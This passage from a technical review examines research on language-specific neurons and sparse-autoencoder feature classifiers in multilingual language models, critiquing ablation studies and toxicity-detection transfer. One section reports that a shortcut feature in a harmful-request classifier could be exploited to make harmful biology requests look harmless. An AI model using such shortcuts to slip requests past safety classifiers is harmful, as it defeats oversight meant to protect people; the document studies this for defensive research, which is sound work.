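As with activation scores, the remedy is to report the loss for every combination of language and topic, or to measure it on parallel text. If B had no sport texts, its loss would be zero, and the sport unit would look perfectly specific to A.

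A parallel test set also helps when the selection corpus was unbalanced. A search of that corpus could select the sport unit as specific to language A, but removing the unit would reduce the classifier's performance equally in both languages on translations of the same articles.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

LAPE selects neurons based on their activity, but an active neuron may contribute nothing to the output. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) therefore propose calling neurons language-specific only if removing them harms performance in the target language more than in others. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a general language model.

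To find candidates, they start from the model's output score and divide it among the neurons, layer by layer, so that each layer's shares add up to the same total. This gives each neuron a relevance $R$ for every text. They then compute the kurtosis of these values for each language,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $R$. They select neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others.

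Kurtosis is an odd choice for this purpose. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on a share $p$ of the texts and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which is 1 for a neuron that matters on half of all Vietnamese texts and 98 for one that matters on 1% of them. A neuron for Vietnamese football reports could therefore outrank one that matters for Vietnamese in general. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates and rely on ablation for proof, so the ablation results are the part to check.

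They fixed the selected neurons at zero and measured accuracy on one multiple-choice test per language:

| Neurons fixed at zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English, CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Vietnamese, CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese, CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Chinese, LAPE | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
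| Random, as many as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese neurons give the clearest result. Removing them lowered the Vietnamese test score by 14.9 points, while removing random neurons lowered it by only 1.2. But removing the Vietnamese neurons also lowered the English score by 10.6 points, almost as much as removing the English neurons did. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, less than removing random neurons did, and lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8. This contradicts the paper's claim that CRANE beats the random baseline in every setting.

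Le and Li sum up each result in a score that combines precision and recall. With $\Delta_\ell$ for the loss in the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ for the largest loss in any other language and $S_\ell$ for the original accuracy,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell},$$

and the score is their harmonic mean. It was 0.47 for Vietnamese, 0.33 for English and 0.08 for Chinese, where the random neurons had 0.15.

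General damage to the model raises this score. A set that harms every language equally still has a precision of 0.5. A model so damaged that it guessed among the four options on all three tests would get an "English" score of 0.53 and a "Chinese" score of 0.30, both higher than CRANE's. The table of raw losses is therefore a better guide than the summary score.

The tests have the same problem as the corpora, because the task changes with the language. MMLU and C-Eval consist of exam questions, whereas Belebele, used for Vietnamese, tests reading comprehension. A neuron that helps the model find an answer in a passage would look specific to Vietnamese for the same reason that the sport unit looks like a unit for A. Belebele also exists in English and Chinese, so using it for all three languages would have avoided this.

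Switching off the LAPE neurons did less damage than switching off random ones in most cases. This may be because LAPE picks neurons that are silent on most text, so fixing them at zero changes little. On open-ended questions, removing the Chinese LAPE neurons raised the grade of the Chinese answers from 2.37 to 2.67 out of 10. Tang and colleagues had seen a large drop in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Model size might explain the different results, but so might noise in the grades.

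Le and Li also removed the same neurons from the chat version of the model without searching again. Removing the Vietnamese neurons still lowered the Vietnamese test score by 12 points, so at least part of their function remained after the additional training. But for open-ended answers, removing the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese grade more (from 7.01 to 3.24) than removing the Vietnamese neurons did (to 4.94).

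### Comparing whole distributions

The selection method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, goes back to activations but drops LAPE's cut-off at zero. For neuron $j$ and languages $k$ and $k'$, it measures how much the two distributions of activations overlap:

$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv.$$

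The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It then selects the 1% of neurons where this value is lowest. Each selected neuron belongs jointly to the languages in the smaller group, or counts as a single-language neuron if that group contains only one.

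In the general language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the threshold was an overlap of 0.40. The best possible accuracy in telling two equally common languages apart from a neuron's activation on a single token is $1 - S/2$, where $S$ is the overlap, so it is 80% at this threshold.

Using Wikipedia text in seven languages, the study found 2,972 single-language neurons, compared with 4,587 for LAPE. To ablate a language's neurons, the researchers replaced each activation with the neuron's average in the other six languages, then measured how much the model's loss rose. Averaged over the languages, the loss in the target language rose 4.9 times as much per neuron as it did for LAPE on other Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+. FLORES+ is parallel text, so a difference in topic can't explain the result.

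The size of the advantage depends heavily on the replacement value. The table shows the rise in loss on Wikipedia text in the target language:

| Neurons for | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | New method, zero | New method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
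| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Mean of all seven languages | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Setting the new method's neurons to zero does slightly less total damage than setting LAPE's to zero. The new method has fewer neurons, so its damage per neuron is still higher, but the ratio is about 2.4 instead of 4.9.

The selected English neurons have an average activation of 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in the other languages. Fixing them at zero barely changes their activation on English text, so it is hardly an ablation. Replacing them with 0.69 gives the network activations typical of another language. The resulting damage shows that the model reacts to the wrong value, which is evidence that it uses these neurons. But supplying a misleading signal may do more harm than removing a signal, so the two columns measure somewhat different things.

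To check whether any shift of that size could have caused the damage, the researchers picked an equal number of random neurons from the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart. The loss rose by 0.013 on average, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. They used only three random sets, but a roughly 90-fold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

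This control is weaker evidence that the damage is confined to one language. Replacement barely changes the selected neurons' activations in the off-target languages, because the replacement value is the average activation in those languages. It changes the random neurons' activations in all of those languages, and the resulting damage was the same in the target and off-target languages.

The effect carried over to tasks. On Belebele, which here had the same questions in all seven languages, replacing a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.94 points and barely changed it in the others. Replacing the LAPE neurons in the same way lowered accuracy by 2.75 points. Using the same questions makes this a much better comparison than a separate test for each language, although the model's accuracy was only 47% to begin with, and guessing would give 25%.

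Chinese is the exception throughout. The method found just 27 single-language neurons for it, and replacing them had almost no effect. Most of the neurons that separate Chinese from other languages also separate Japanese, and replacing the 232 neurons assigned to the pair raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The paper attributes this overlap to the characters the two languages share. If that is right, the shared neurons respond at least partly to script, and some of the "Japanese" neurons may respond to characters that only Japanese uses.

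The researchers also tried to make the model switch languages. They again replaced the activations of the English neurons, while setting the neurons of the desired language to their usual values. This produced the desired language in 75% of cases when they used the English neurons with negative average activations on English, but in only 15% when they used those with positive averages. With LAPE's neurons it almost never worked. LAPE misses the neurons with negative averages because it treats a negative activation as inactive.

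### Ablation in a fine-tuned classifier

These experiments used models that predict text. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a multilingual text classifier in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They added a classification layer to Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, and fine-tuned both on 100,000 English examples from XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the classifiers on Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. They also trained the models on XQuAD, where the answer to a question is a short piece of a given passage.

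They selected neurons with LAPE on Wikipedia text in 16 languages and changed their activations during the test. The results for Llama 3.1 are accuracy for XNLI and the share of exactly correct answers for XQuAD:

| Test | Unchanged | Own-language average | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
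| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41% | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38% | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56% | 10% | 33% | 33% |

Setting a language's neurons to zero lowered XNLI scores by at most 1.5 points, even though it clearly raised the model's perplexity on text in that language. A model can need these neurons to predict the next Hindi word and still classify Hindi sentences quite well without them. This is a good reason not to assume that language neurons found in a text-generating model also matter in a classifier built on it.

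Mondal and colleagues conclude that setting neurons to zero generally does not reduce task performance much. Their XQuAD results contradict this for the LAPE neurons, since exact matches fell by 9 to 23 points in Llama 3.1 and by even more in Mistral Nemo for two of the three languages. The effect may differ between XQuAD and XNLI because XQuAD's answers are words in the target language, whereas XNLI's are one of three labels.

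The Chinese row also shows that these neurons do more than signal "Chinese". Setting them to their average on Chinese text should preserve that signal and remove only the variation around it, yet exact matches fell from 56% to 10%. A score that gives credit for partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers were probably still close to correct.

The study mainly aimed to improve the weaker languages, but it did not succeed. Fine-tuning only the English neurons, only the Vietnamese ones or both gave 80.1% to 80.2% on Vietnamese XNLI, compared with 80.5% without this step. Fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. The researchers also trained the attention layers at the same time, and suspect that this was already enough for the task. All the training examples were in English, on which Vietnamese neurons are rarely active, so training may have changed those neurons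 very little. The experiment shows that this fine-tuning method doesn't help, but it is weak evidence about what the neurons do.

### Removing what languages share

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead removed features that several languages share and checked how much information about grammar remained.

They used two general language models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya 23, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each. They also trained linear probes on the same layer to predict properties such as number, gender and tense, one for each property and language. For each probe, they estimated how much every autoencoder feature affected the prediction and kept the top 32. A feature counted as multilingual if it made this list in at least two languages. One feature was among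 the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

In Llama 3, removing all the multilingual features lowered the probes' average score to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%. The probes therefore depend mostly on a small set of widely shared features. The paper reports that features from a single language's list mattered much less.

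Part of this follows from how the researchers chose the features. They ranked them by how many languages shared them *and* by the average strength of their effect on the probes, so the top quarter contains features already known to have strong effects. A comparison with equally strong features from one language's list would show how much the sharing itself matters. The autoencoders were also trained on mostly English text, so they were unlikely to develop a feature for, say, Hindi gender alone. This may make grammar look more widely shared than it is.

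The ablation measures the effect on the probes, which the language model never uses. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model generated. They tested this link directly for a few features by fixing one feature for tense, number or gender at a very high or low value while a model translated a sentence. This often changed the intended property in the translation and rarely affected the others, though for some properties a single feature was not enough.

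### What each study calls specific

The studies agree that some neurons matter more for one language than for others. They disagree about which neurons these are, partly because they use the word "specific" for different things. For a hypothetical Arabic unit, the criteria would give these answers:

| Behaviour of the unit | LAPE | Overlap of distributions | Damage when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
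| Active only on Arabic, with an exact copy elsewhere | specific | specific | not specific |
| Always active, but much more strongly on Arabic | not specific | specific | depends on use |
| Equally active on all languages, but needed only for Arabic | not specific | not specific | specific |
| Active on anything in the Arabic alphabet, with no other such language in the set | specific | specific | specific, if the model uses it |

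LAPE and *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* selected only partly overlapping sets of neurons in Llama 3.1, with 989 in common. Replacing the shared neurons raised the target language's loss by 0.265 on average, compared with 0.103 for the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selected. Most of the neurons LAPE selected therefore seem to contribute rather little.

Brinkmann and colleagues use another contrast, in which a feature for plural nouns in French and German counts as multilingual, but one that ranks 32nd for French and 33rd for German does not, even if its effects in the two languages are almost equal. Their result is also compatible with language-specific neurons, because a model can represent "plural" in the same way for every language and represent "French" separately.

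A neuron found using text in one language isn't necessarily specific to that language. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used Spanish text to find neurons in the general language model BLOOM that predict concepts such as "earthquake". When they activated these neurons, the model wrote coherent text about the concept in English rather than Spanish. Someone who had searched only Spanish text, and measured the damage from switching the neurons off only on Spanish, could have mistaken these concept neurons for Spanish-specific ones.

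## Classifiers built from sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can also build a classifier from units, rather than ablate units in a finished network, so that they know each unit's contribution from the start. They have mostly done this with sparse-autoencoder features of general language models, leaving the language model unchanged and training only a small layer on top, or none at all. The results therefore concern real text classifiers, but not fine-tuned ones like the emotion classifier based on XLM-R.

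### From features to a class

An autoencoder produces one activation $z_{t,j}$ for each token $t$ and feature $j$, but a text classifier needs one value per feature for the whole text. Pooling reduces the first to the second, usually by taking the sum or the maximum over tokens. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, added up the activations and then kept only whether the total exceeded 1:

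$$F_j = \sum_t z_{t,j}, \qquad b_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_j > 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A logistic regression then turns these zeros and ones into a probability, for instance that the text is toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j b_j .$$

Training changes only the weights $\beta_j$. An autoencoder may have 16,000 or 131,000 features, which is too many weights for anyone to read. Adding the penalty $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ to the training error sets most of them to exactly zero. Gallifant and colleagues instead used a squared penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely sets them to zero, so a reader can examine only the largest ones.

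Each weight determines how much an active feature changes the odds of the label. Suppose half of the training texts are harmful, a feature is active on 12% of all texts, and 80% of those texts are harmless. A regression on this feature alone would give it a weight of about −1.55 for "harmful", which multiplies the odds by 0.21. If a text had a 90% probability of being harmful based on the other features, this feature being active would lower the probability to 66%.

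Learned shortcuts are easier to find in a classifier built from sparse-autoencoder features than in a fine-tuned network. A learned shortcut is a real property that a classifier uses only because it coincided with the class in training. Fine-tuning can spread a shortcut over every layer. With sparse-autoencoder features, the language model is never trained on the class labels, so the link between a feature and a class must be in the weights of the last layer. A researcher can list the features with the largest weights, read the texts that activate them, and judge whether those features are relevant to the task.

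The list can still mislead. A feature's description may be wrong. If two features are always active together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, so a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the class. Pooling also makes features more likely to count as active in longer texts. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000, independently of everything else, is active somewhere in 2% of texts with 20 tokens and in 18% of texts with 200. If the toxic texts in a collection are longer than the others, many irrelevant features will look like signs of toxicity.

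### Identifying a language by counting features

The simplest classifier of this kind has no weights to train. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identifies the language of a text by counting how often each language's features are active:

$$s_k = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}_k} \sum_t \mathbb{1}[z_{t,j} > 0],$$

where $\mathcal{F}_k$ is the set of features specific to language $k$. The language with the highest count wins.

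The features come from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and were selected by stricter criteria than plain LAPE uses. Each feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its activation rate in every other language had to be below half of its highest rate. The search found 540 such features among about 2.1 million. It could have found none, whereas a search for a fixed 1% of units always returns some.

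On WiLI-2018, a language identification benchmark, the classifier scored slightly below fastText in 15 languages. The same method with language-specific neurons did poorly. In two Gemma 2 models, the feature and neuron classifiers were both broadly comparable to fastText overall but weak in certain languages, including Turkish. The features were selected using texts from other collections (FLORES+, XNLI and PAWS-X), so they can't depend entirely on the style of those texts.

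The comparison gives little evidence about whether the features represent a language in any abstract sense. FastText is a small classifier that relies on words and short sequences of characters, and these are evidently enough for the task. Hindi, Thai, Korean, Japanese and Chinese are recognisable from their characters, so only the eight languages in Latin script and the two in Cyrillic can test for anything beyond script. Even for those ten, a few frequent words would usually be enough to identify the language.

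The descriptions of some features suggest that they respond to content. GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions from the 40 examples with the highest activations. A Thai feature supposedly recognises the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one "Brazil" and a Hindi one "Pakistan". But the search required activity in at least 98% of a language's examples, and it is hard to believe that 98% of the Thai sentences mention Thailand. The word may produce the highest activations, but the feature must also respond to much else in Thai. (A "Japanese" feature responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, which nobody would guess from its name.)

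Counting also biases the classifier towards languages with more features. In the paper's example, it labelled a German sentence as Russian. The sentence was about a Russian chess player and gave her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Llama's autoencoders have 26 Russian features and only 13 German ones, and one of the Russian features was active on both spellings of the name.

Suppose every feature is active on 30% of the tokens in its own language and on no others. A German token then adds an average of 3.9 to the German count, and a Russian token adds an average of 7.8 to the Russian count. The two counts are equal when a third of the tokens are Russian and the rest are German, so a text that is 60% German and 40% Russian would be classified as Russian. Dividing each language's count by its average on ordinary text in that language would make the two equal when half the tokens are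 Russian.

The number of language-specific features partly depends on how the autoencoder was trained. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian made up almost all of the training sample for Llama's autoencoders, with English at 74%, yet these languages have fewer specific features than the others. The paper suggests that a well-covered language gets many finer features, each active too rarely for the search to select it. The counts of 13 for German and 26 for Russian therefore don't measure how well the language model has learned each language.

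### The formatting feature

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic with a classifier for harmful requests about biology in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the results like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from the middle layer of a language model, trained on synthetic requests labelled "harmful" or "harmless".

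One feature often had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence for "harmless". The researchers read the examples that activated it and found instructions about the format of academic publications. The feature was active in 10–15% of the examples in three of the synthetic sets, and a large majority of those examples were harmless. The classifier had learned a real correlation in its training data, even though asking for a certain format doesn't make a request harmless.

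The researchers then fixed the feature at zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on these three sets, but not on two other synthetic sets, and hardly changed on the test set labelled "human". The three sets contained the same correlation as the training data, so the shortcut gave correct answers there, and removing it would be expected to lower the scores. The drop therefore doesn't show that the new classifier is worse at recognising harmful requests.

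Bricken and colleagues also showed that they could exploit the correlation to make harmful requests look harmless, both to this classifier and to one trained on raw activations. The second classifier had evidently learned much the same shortcut, but the coordinates it weights are much harder to interpret. Using features made the shortcut visible but did not prevent the classifier from learning it.

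The experiment on translated and encoded text needs care for the same reason. The researchers rewrote one of the synthetic sets in other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and in encodings such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The classifier on features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations, so it put 4% of harmful and harmless pairs in the wrong order instead of 10%. The gap between the two classifiers was wider than on the original set.

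Bricken and colleagues take this as evidence that features may generalise better to other languages and formats. But this rewritten set is one of the three where the formatting feature was active in 10–15% of examples and removing it hurt performance. A feature that recognises requests for academic formatting helps the classifier for the same wrong reason in Korean as in English, so some of the 0.96 could come from a shortcut that works across languages. Repeating the comparison after removing the feature from both sets of inputs would show how much.

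Taking the maximum over all tokens worked best on the synthetic sets, but using only the last token worked best on the "human" set. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per request, and the researchers suspect that this helps it fit peculiarities of the synthetic data. They also trained the autoencoder on extra biology text, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary one.

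### Toxicity across languages

Later studies applied the same idea to toxic text in several languages. Gallifant and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and ready-made autoencoders. They list the languages as English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Russian, but report results for German instead of French.

They compared three ways to classify texts in a language other than English. A classifier could learn from labelled texts in that language, learn from English texts and go straight to the new language, or work with translations into English. For the basic 9-billion-parameter model, the F1 scores were:

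| Language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | With translated input | Overlap of top 20 features with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.969 | – | – | – |
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.593 | 0.061 |

Training in the target language clearly worked best. The paper reports that training in English instead lowered scores by 15–20% for Spanish, Russian and German, but its table shows a wider range for these languages, from 9% for Russian to 25% for German, and a 31% loss for Chinese. If F1 is averaged over both classes here, as it is elsewhere in the paper, guessing would score about 0.5, so the English-trained classifier was of little use for Chinese. The instruction-tuned model had slightly higher transfer scores, with the languages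 in the same order.

The last column gives the Jaccard similarity between the 20 most important features of each classifier and those of the English one. Russian and English share seven or eight of 20 features (a similarity of 0.237), and Chinese and English share about two (0.061). Both overlaps are small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from an autoencoder with 16,384 features would share about 0.02 features on average.

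The overlap can be low even if toxicity has the same features in each language, because when several features carry similar information, small differences in the training texts can decide which of them gets a large weight. In the instruction-tuned model, the 20 features with the largest weights shared almost no members with the 20 whose average activation differed most between toxic and clean texts, though both lists came from the same texts. A comparison of two classifiers trained on separate halves of the English data is missing. If those shared only eight features, an overlap of seven or eight between English and Russian would be little evidence of a difference between the languages.

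Features also had little advantage over the model's raw activations in this task. In layer 20, the basic model's overall score was 0.794 with features and 0.792 with raw activations, and in layer 9 raw activations did better. The paper reports larger advantages for features in other comparisons, but in those the raw-activation classifier used only the last token while the feature classifier used all tokens, so pooling may account for part of the difference.

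*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, goes without a trained layer here too. It covers 13 languages, each with about 4,000 texts for finding features and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic. Each feature gets the score

$$\Delta_j = P(\text{active}\mid\text{toxic}) - P(\text{active}\mid\text{clean}),$$

where "active" means active on at least one token. The classifier takes the one to ten features with the highest scores in a layer and marks a text as toxic if any of them is active.

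On English, this rule reached an F1 above 0.90 in Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Since half the texts are toxic, marking every text as toxic would give an F1 of 0.67 for the toxic class. Using more features helped little, which the "any" rule may partly explain. If each feature is wrongly active on 2% of clean texts, independently of the others, ten features together will wrongly mark 18%. The 0.90 is a little optimistic because it comes from the layer that did best on the test texts, although the paper shows that the first 4,000 texts are enough to pick a layer nearly as good.

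*Qwen-Scope* then compared languages in pairs by their ten highest-scoring features. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and among European languages, and somewhat higher in the larger model. English features worked well on Russian and French, less well on Arabic and Chinese, and worst on Amharic. The paper concludes that only some toxicity features are shared across languages and that transfer declines with linguistic distance. Brinkmann and colleagues had also looked in the middle layers for grammatical features shared across languages.

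Linguistic distance does not explain the results for Gemma well. German is much closer to English than Russian is and uses the same alphabet, yet the English classifier scored 0.888 on Russian and 0.710 on German. German can't simply be a harder language for Gemma, because a classifier trained on German scored 0.945. The German texts must differ from the English ones in some way that the Russian texts do not.

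### Concept, vocabulary or data collection

At least three explanations are possible. Speakers of different languages may regard different things as toxic. They may mean the same thing but express it with words that activate different features. Or whoever assembled the data may have chosen toxic texts from different sources and by different rules for each language.

The translation experiment should help with the second explanation. If vocabulary were the obstacle, the English classifier should do better on a Chinese text once it is translated into English. The scores with and without translation differ by at most 0.003 in every language and in both versions of the model, so the obstacle seems to be the content of the texts or their labels, not the language. However, translation may soften insults, which would cancel some of the benefit. The paper also describes the condition once as testing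 on translations and once as training on them, so it is not certain what the scores compare. It is also surprising that the scores agree so closely when the wording of the texts is entirely different.

The way people collected the data is better documented for a related corpus. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, extended a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewritings to nine languages. This collection was the foundation for the shared task that both toxicity studies cite as the source of their data. The classification dataset may have used other sources or filters, so the table shows how such data come about rather than the exact origin of the texts in the two studies:

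| Language | Where the toxic texts came from | How the researchers selected them |
|---|---|---|
| German | Social media comments, mainly about politics in Germany or the US | Labels for offensive, toxic or hateful text in three datasets |
| Chinese | Social media comments about gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues | One to five words from a list of toxic keywords, and a high score from a toxicity classifier |
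| Hindi | Posts from platforms popular in India | Labels "offensive" and "profane" |
| Amharic | Tweets from two earlier studies | Label "offensive" |
| Arabic | Datasets of Levantine and Tunisian dialects and of misogyny, plus translated English comments | Combination of several existing datasets |

Dementieva and colleagues define toxicity as vulgar or profane language and exclude deep insults and hatred of groups, but one of their German source datasets consists of hate speech. Annotators could make 31% of the German candidates polite (1,103 of 3,521) and 72% of the Chinese ones (1,000 of 1,380). The Chinese candidates had already gone through stricter filters, so these shares don't measure a difference between the languages, but they do show that "toxic" meant different things in the data the researchers started with.

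These choices could easily produce the low transfer scores. An English classifier that has learned to recognise swear words will miss a hateful German comment that contains none. A classifier trained on German comments can learn that such comments are toxic, but also that political comments are often toxic, if the clean German texts are about other subjects. Gallifant and colleagues tested each native classifier on texts from the same dataset, so both kinds of learning would raise its score. The 0.235 gap between the two German scores may therefore reflect the effect of language, a difference in what the labels mean, and a shortcut that only the German classifier could learn.

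Gemma and Qwen both handle Russian well and Chinese poorly, but this agreement is only weak confirmation. Although the models are independent, both studies cite the same collection, so any peculiarity of its Chinese texts would affect both.

Testing on a second source in the same language would separate the effect of the source from that of the language. If an English classifier's performance dropped as much on English political comments as it does on German ones, the drop would have little to do with German. Gallifant and colleagues suggest testing on new domains as a next step, such as social media after training on news.

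Another test uses the sentence pairs of Dementieva and colleagues, each made up of a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite with the same subject and nearly the same meaning. A feature for politics should be equally active on both sentences. A feature for swearing and a feature for toxicity in a broader sense should both be active only on the toxic sentence, because annotators mostly made sentences polite by replacing the rude words. Telling these two features apart requires hostile sentences without rude words and friendly sentences with them.

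*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists Multilingual HateCheck, which tests classifiers on particular functions in ten languages, and ToxiGen, which has 274,000 machine-generated toxic and benign statements about protected groups. ToxiGen is only in English, but its design is useful because mentioning a group doesn't by itself reveal the label.

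### Topic as a shortcut

A topic can predict a class it has nothing to do with. A classifier meant to recognise a writer's first language from mistakes in English may instead learn that people who mention Stockholm are often Swedish. It will score well on test texts from the same forum as the training texts, but fail on Swedes who write about cooking.

A worked example shows why training favours such shortcuts. Take a collection in which half the texts are toxic. Of the toxic texts, 80% are about politics and 70% contain a swear word. Of the clean ones, 20% are about politics and 5% contain a swear word. Topic and swearing are otherwise unrelated. With one feature for each, the best logistic regression is

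$$s = -2.54 + 2.77\,b_{\text{politics}} + 3.79\,b_{\text{swearing}},$$

and it marks a text as toxic if $s > 0$. Either feature is enough for that, so this classifier marks every political text as toxic.

| Classifier | Accuracy on this collection | Accuracy if topic and toxicity are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing only | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Swearing and politics | 85.0% | 66.3% |

The last column assumes that half the toxic and half the clean texts are about politics. The shortcut gains 2.5 points on test texts from the same collection and loses 16 points elsewhere. Someone who saw only the first column would keep the shortcut. But the weight of 2.77 on politics is easy to notice in a classifier built from readable features.

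The selection rule in *Qwen-Scope* would do worse here. If the politics feature is active on exactly the political texts and the swearing feature on exactly the texts with swear words, their scores are $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$ and $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$. Both would be near the top of the list of "toxicity features". If only half the toxic texts contained a swear word, the politics feature would be first. The 1,000 test texts would not reveal the mistake, because they come from the same collection.

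There are several ways to remove a topic shortcut, and they fail in different circumstances.

Deleting the feature and retraining, as Bricken and colleagues did, works if no other feature carries the same information. If a politics feature is deleted, features for elections, parliaments and party names would probably remain, and retraining would move the weight to them. It therefore makes sense to check the new weights after a deletion and to test how the classifier treats clean political texts.

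Balancing the training texts addresses the cause. The weighting that separated language from topic in the earlier sport example works for class and topic too. Each text with topic $t$ and class $y$ gets the weight

$$w_{t,y} = \frac{P(t)\,P(y)}{P(t,y)},$$

which makes topic and class independent in the weighted data. In the example, this lowers the weight of the politics feature from 2.77 to 0, while the weight of the swearing feature stays at 3.79. No list of political features is necessary, but somebody has to label the topics, and there must be some clean political texts to begin with.

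For a network that is still in training, a third method penalises activations that reveal the topic. A second classifier tries to predict the topic from the same activations, and the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topic}},$$

so that it benefits when the second classifier makes mistakes. This can reach shortcuts that fine-tuning has spread over many neurons, where deleting one feature would not help. But the second classifier's failure shows only that *it* can't find the topic, and a stronger probe trained afterwards might. A large $\lambda$ can also remove information that the task needs, since whether a sentence is an insult sometimes depends on its subject.

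In a multilingual classifier, each language may need its own correction. If toxic German texts are mostly about politics and toxic Chinese texts are mostly about gender, balancing politics over the whole collection would still let the classifier use gender as a shortcut in Chinese. It might not even remove the German shortcut, because the clean political texts that balance the collection could all be in Chinese. The weights therefore have to balance topic and class within each language. *Qwen-Scope* already uses equal numbers of toxic and clean texts in each language, which stops language from predicting the class but does not balance topics within each language.
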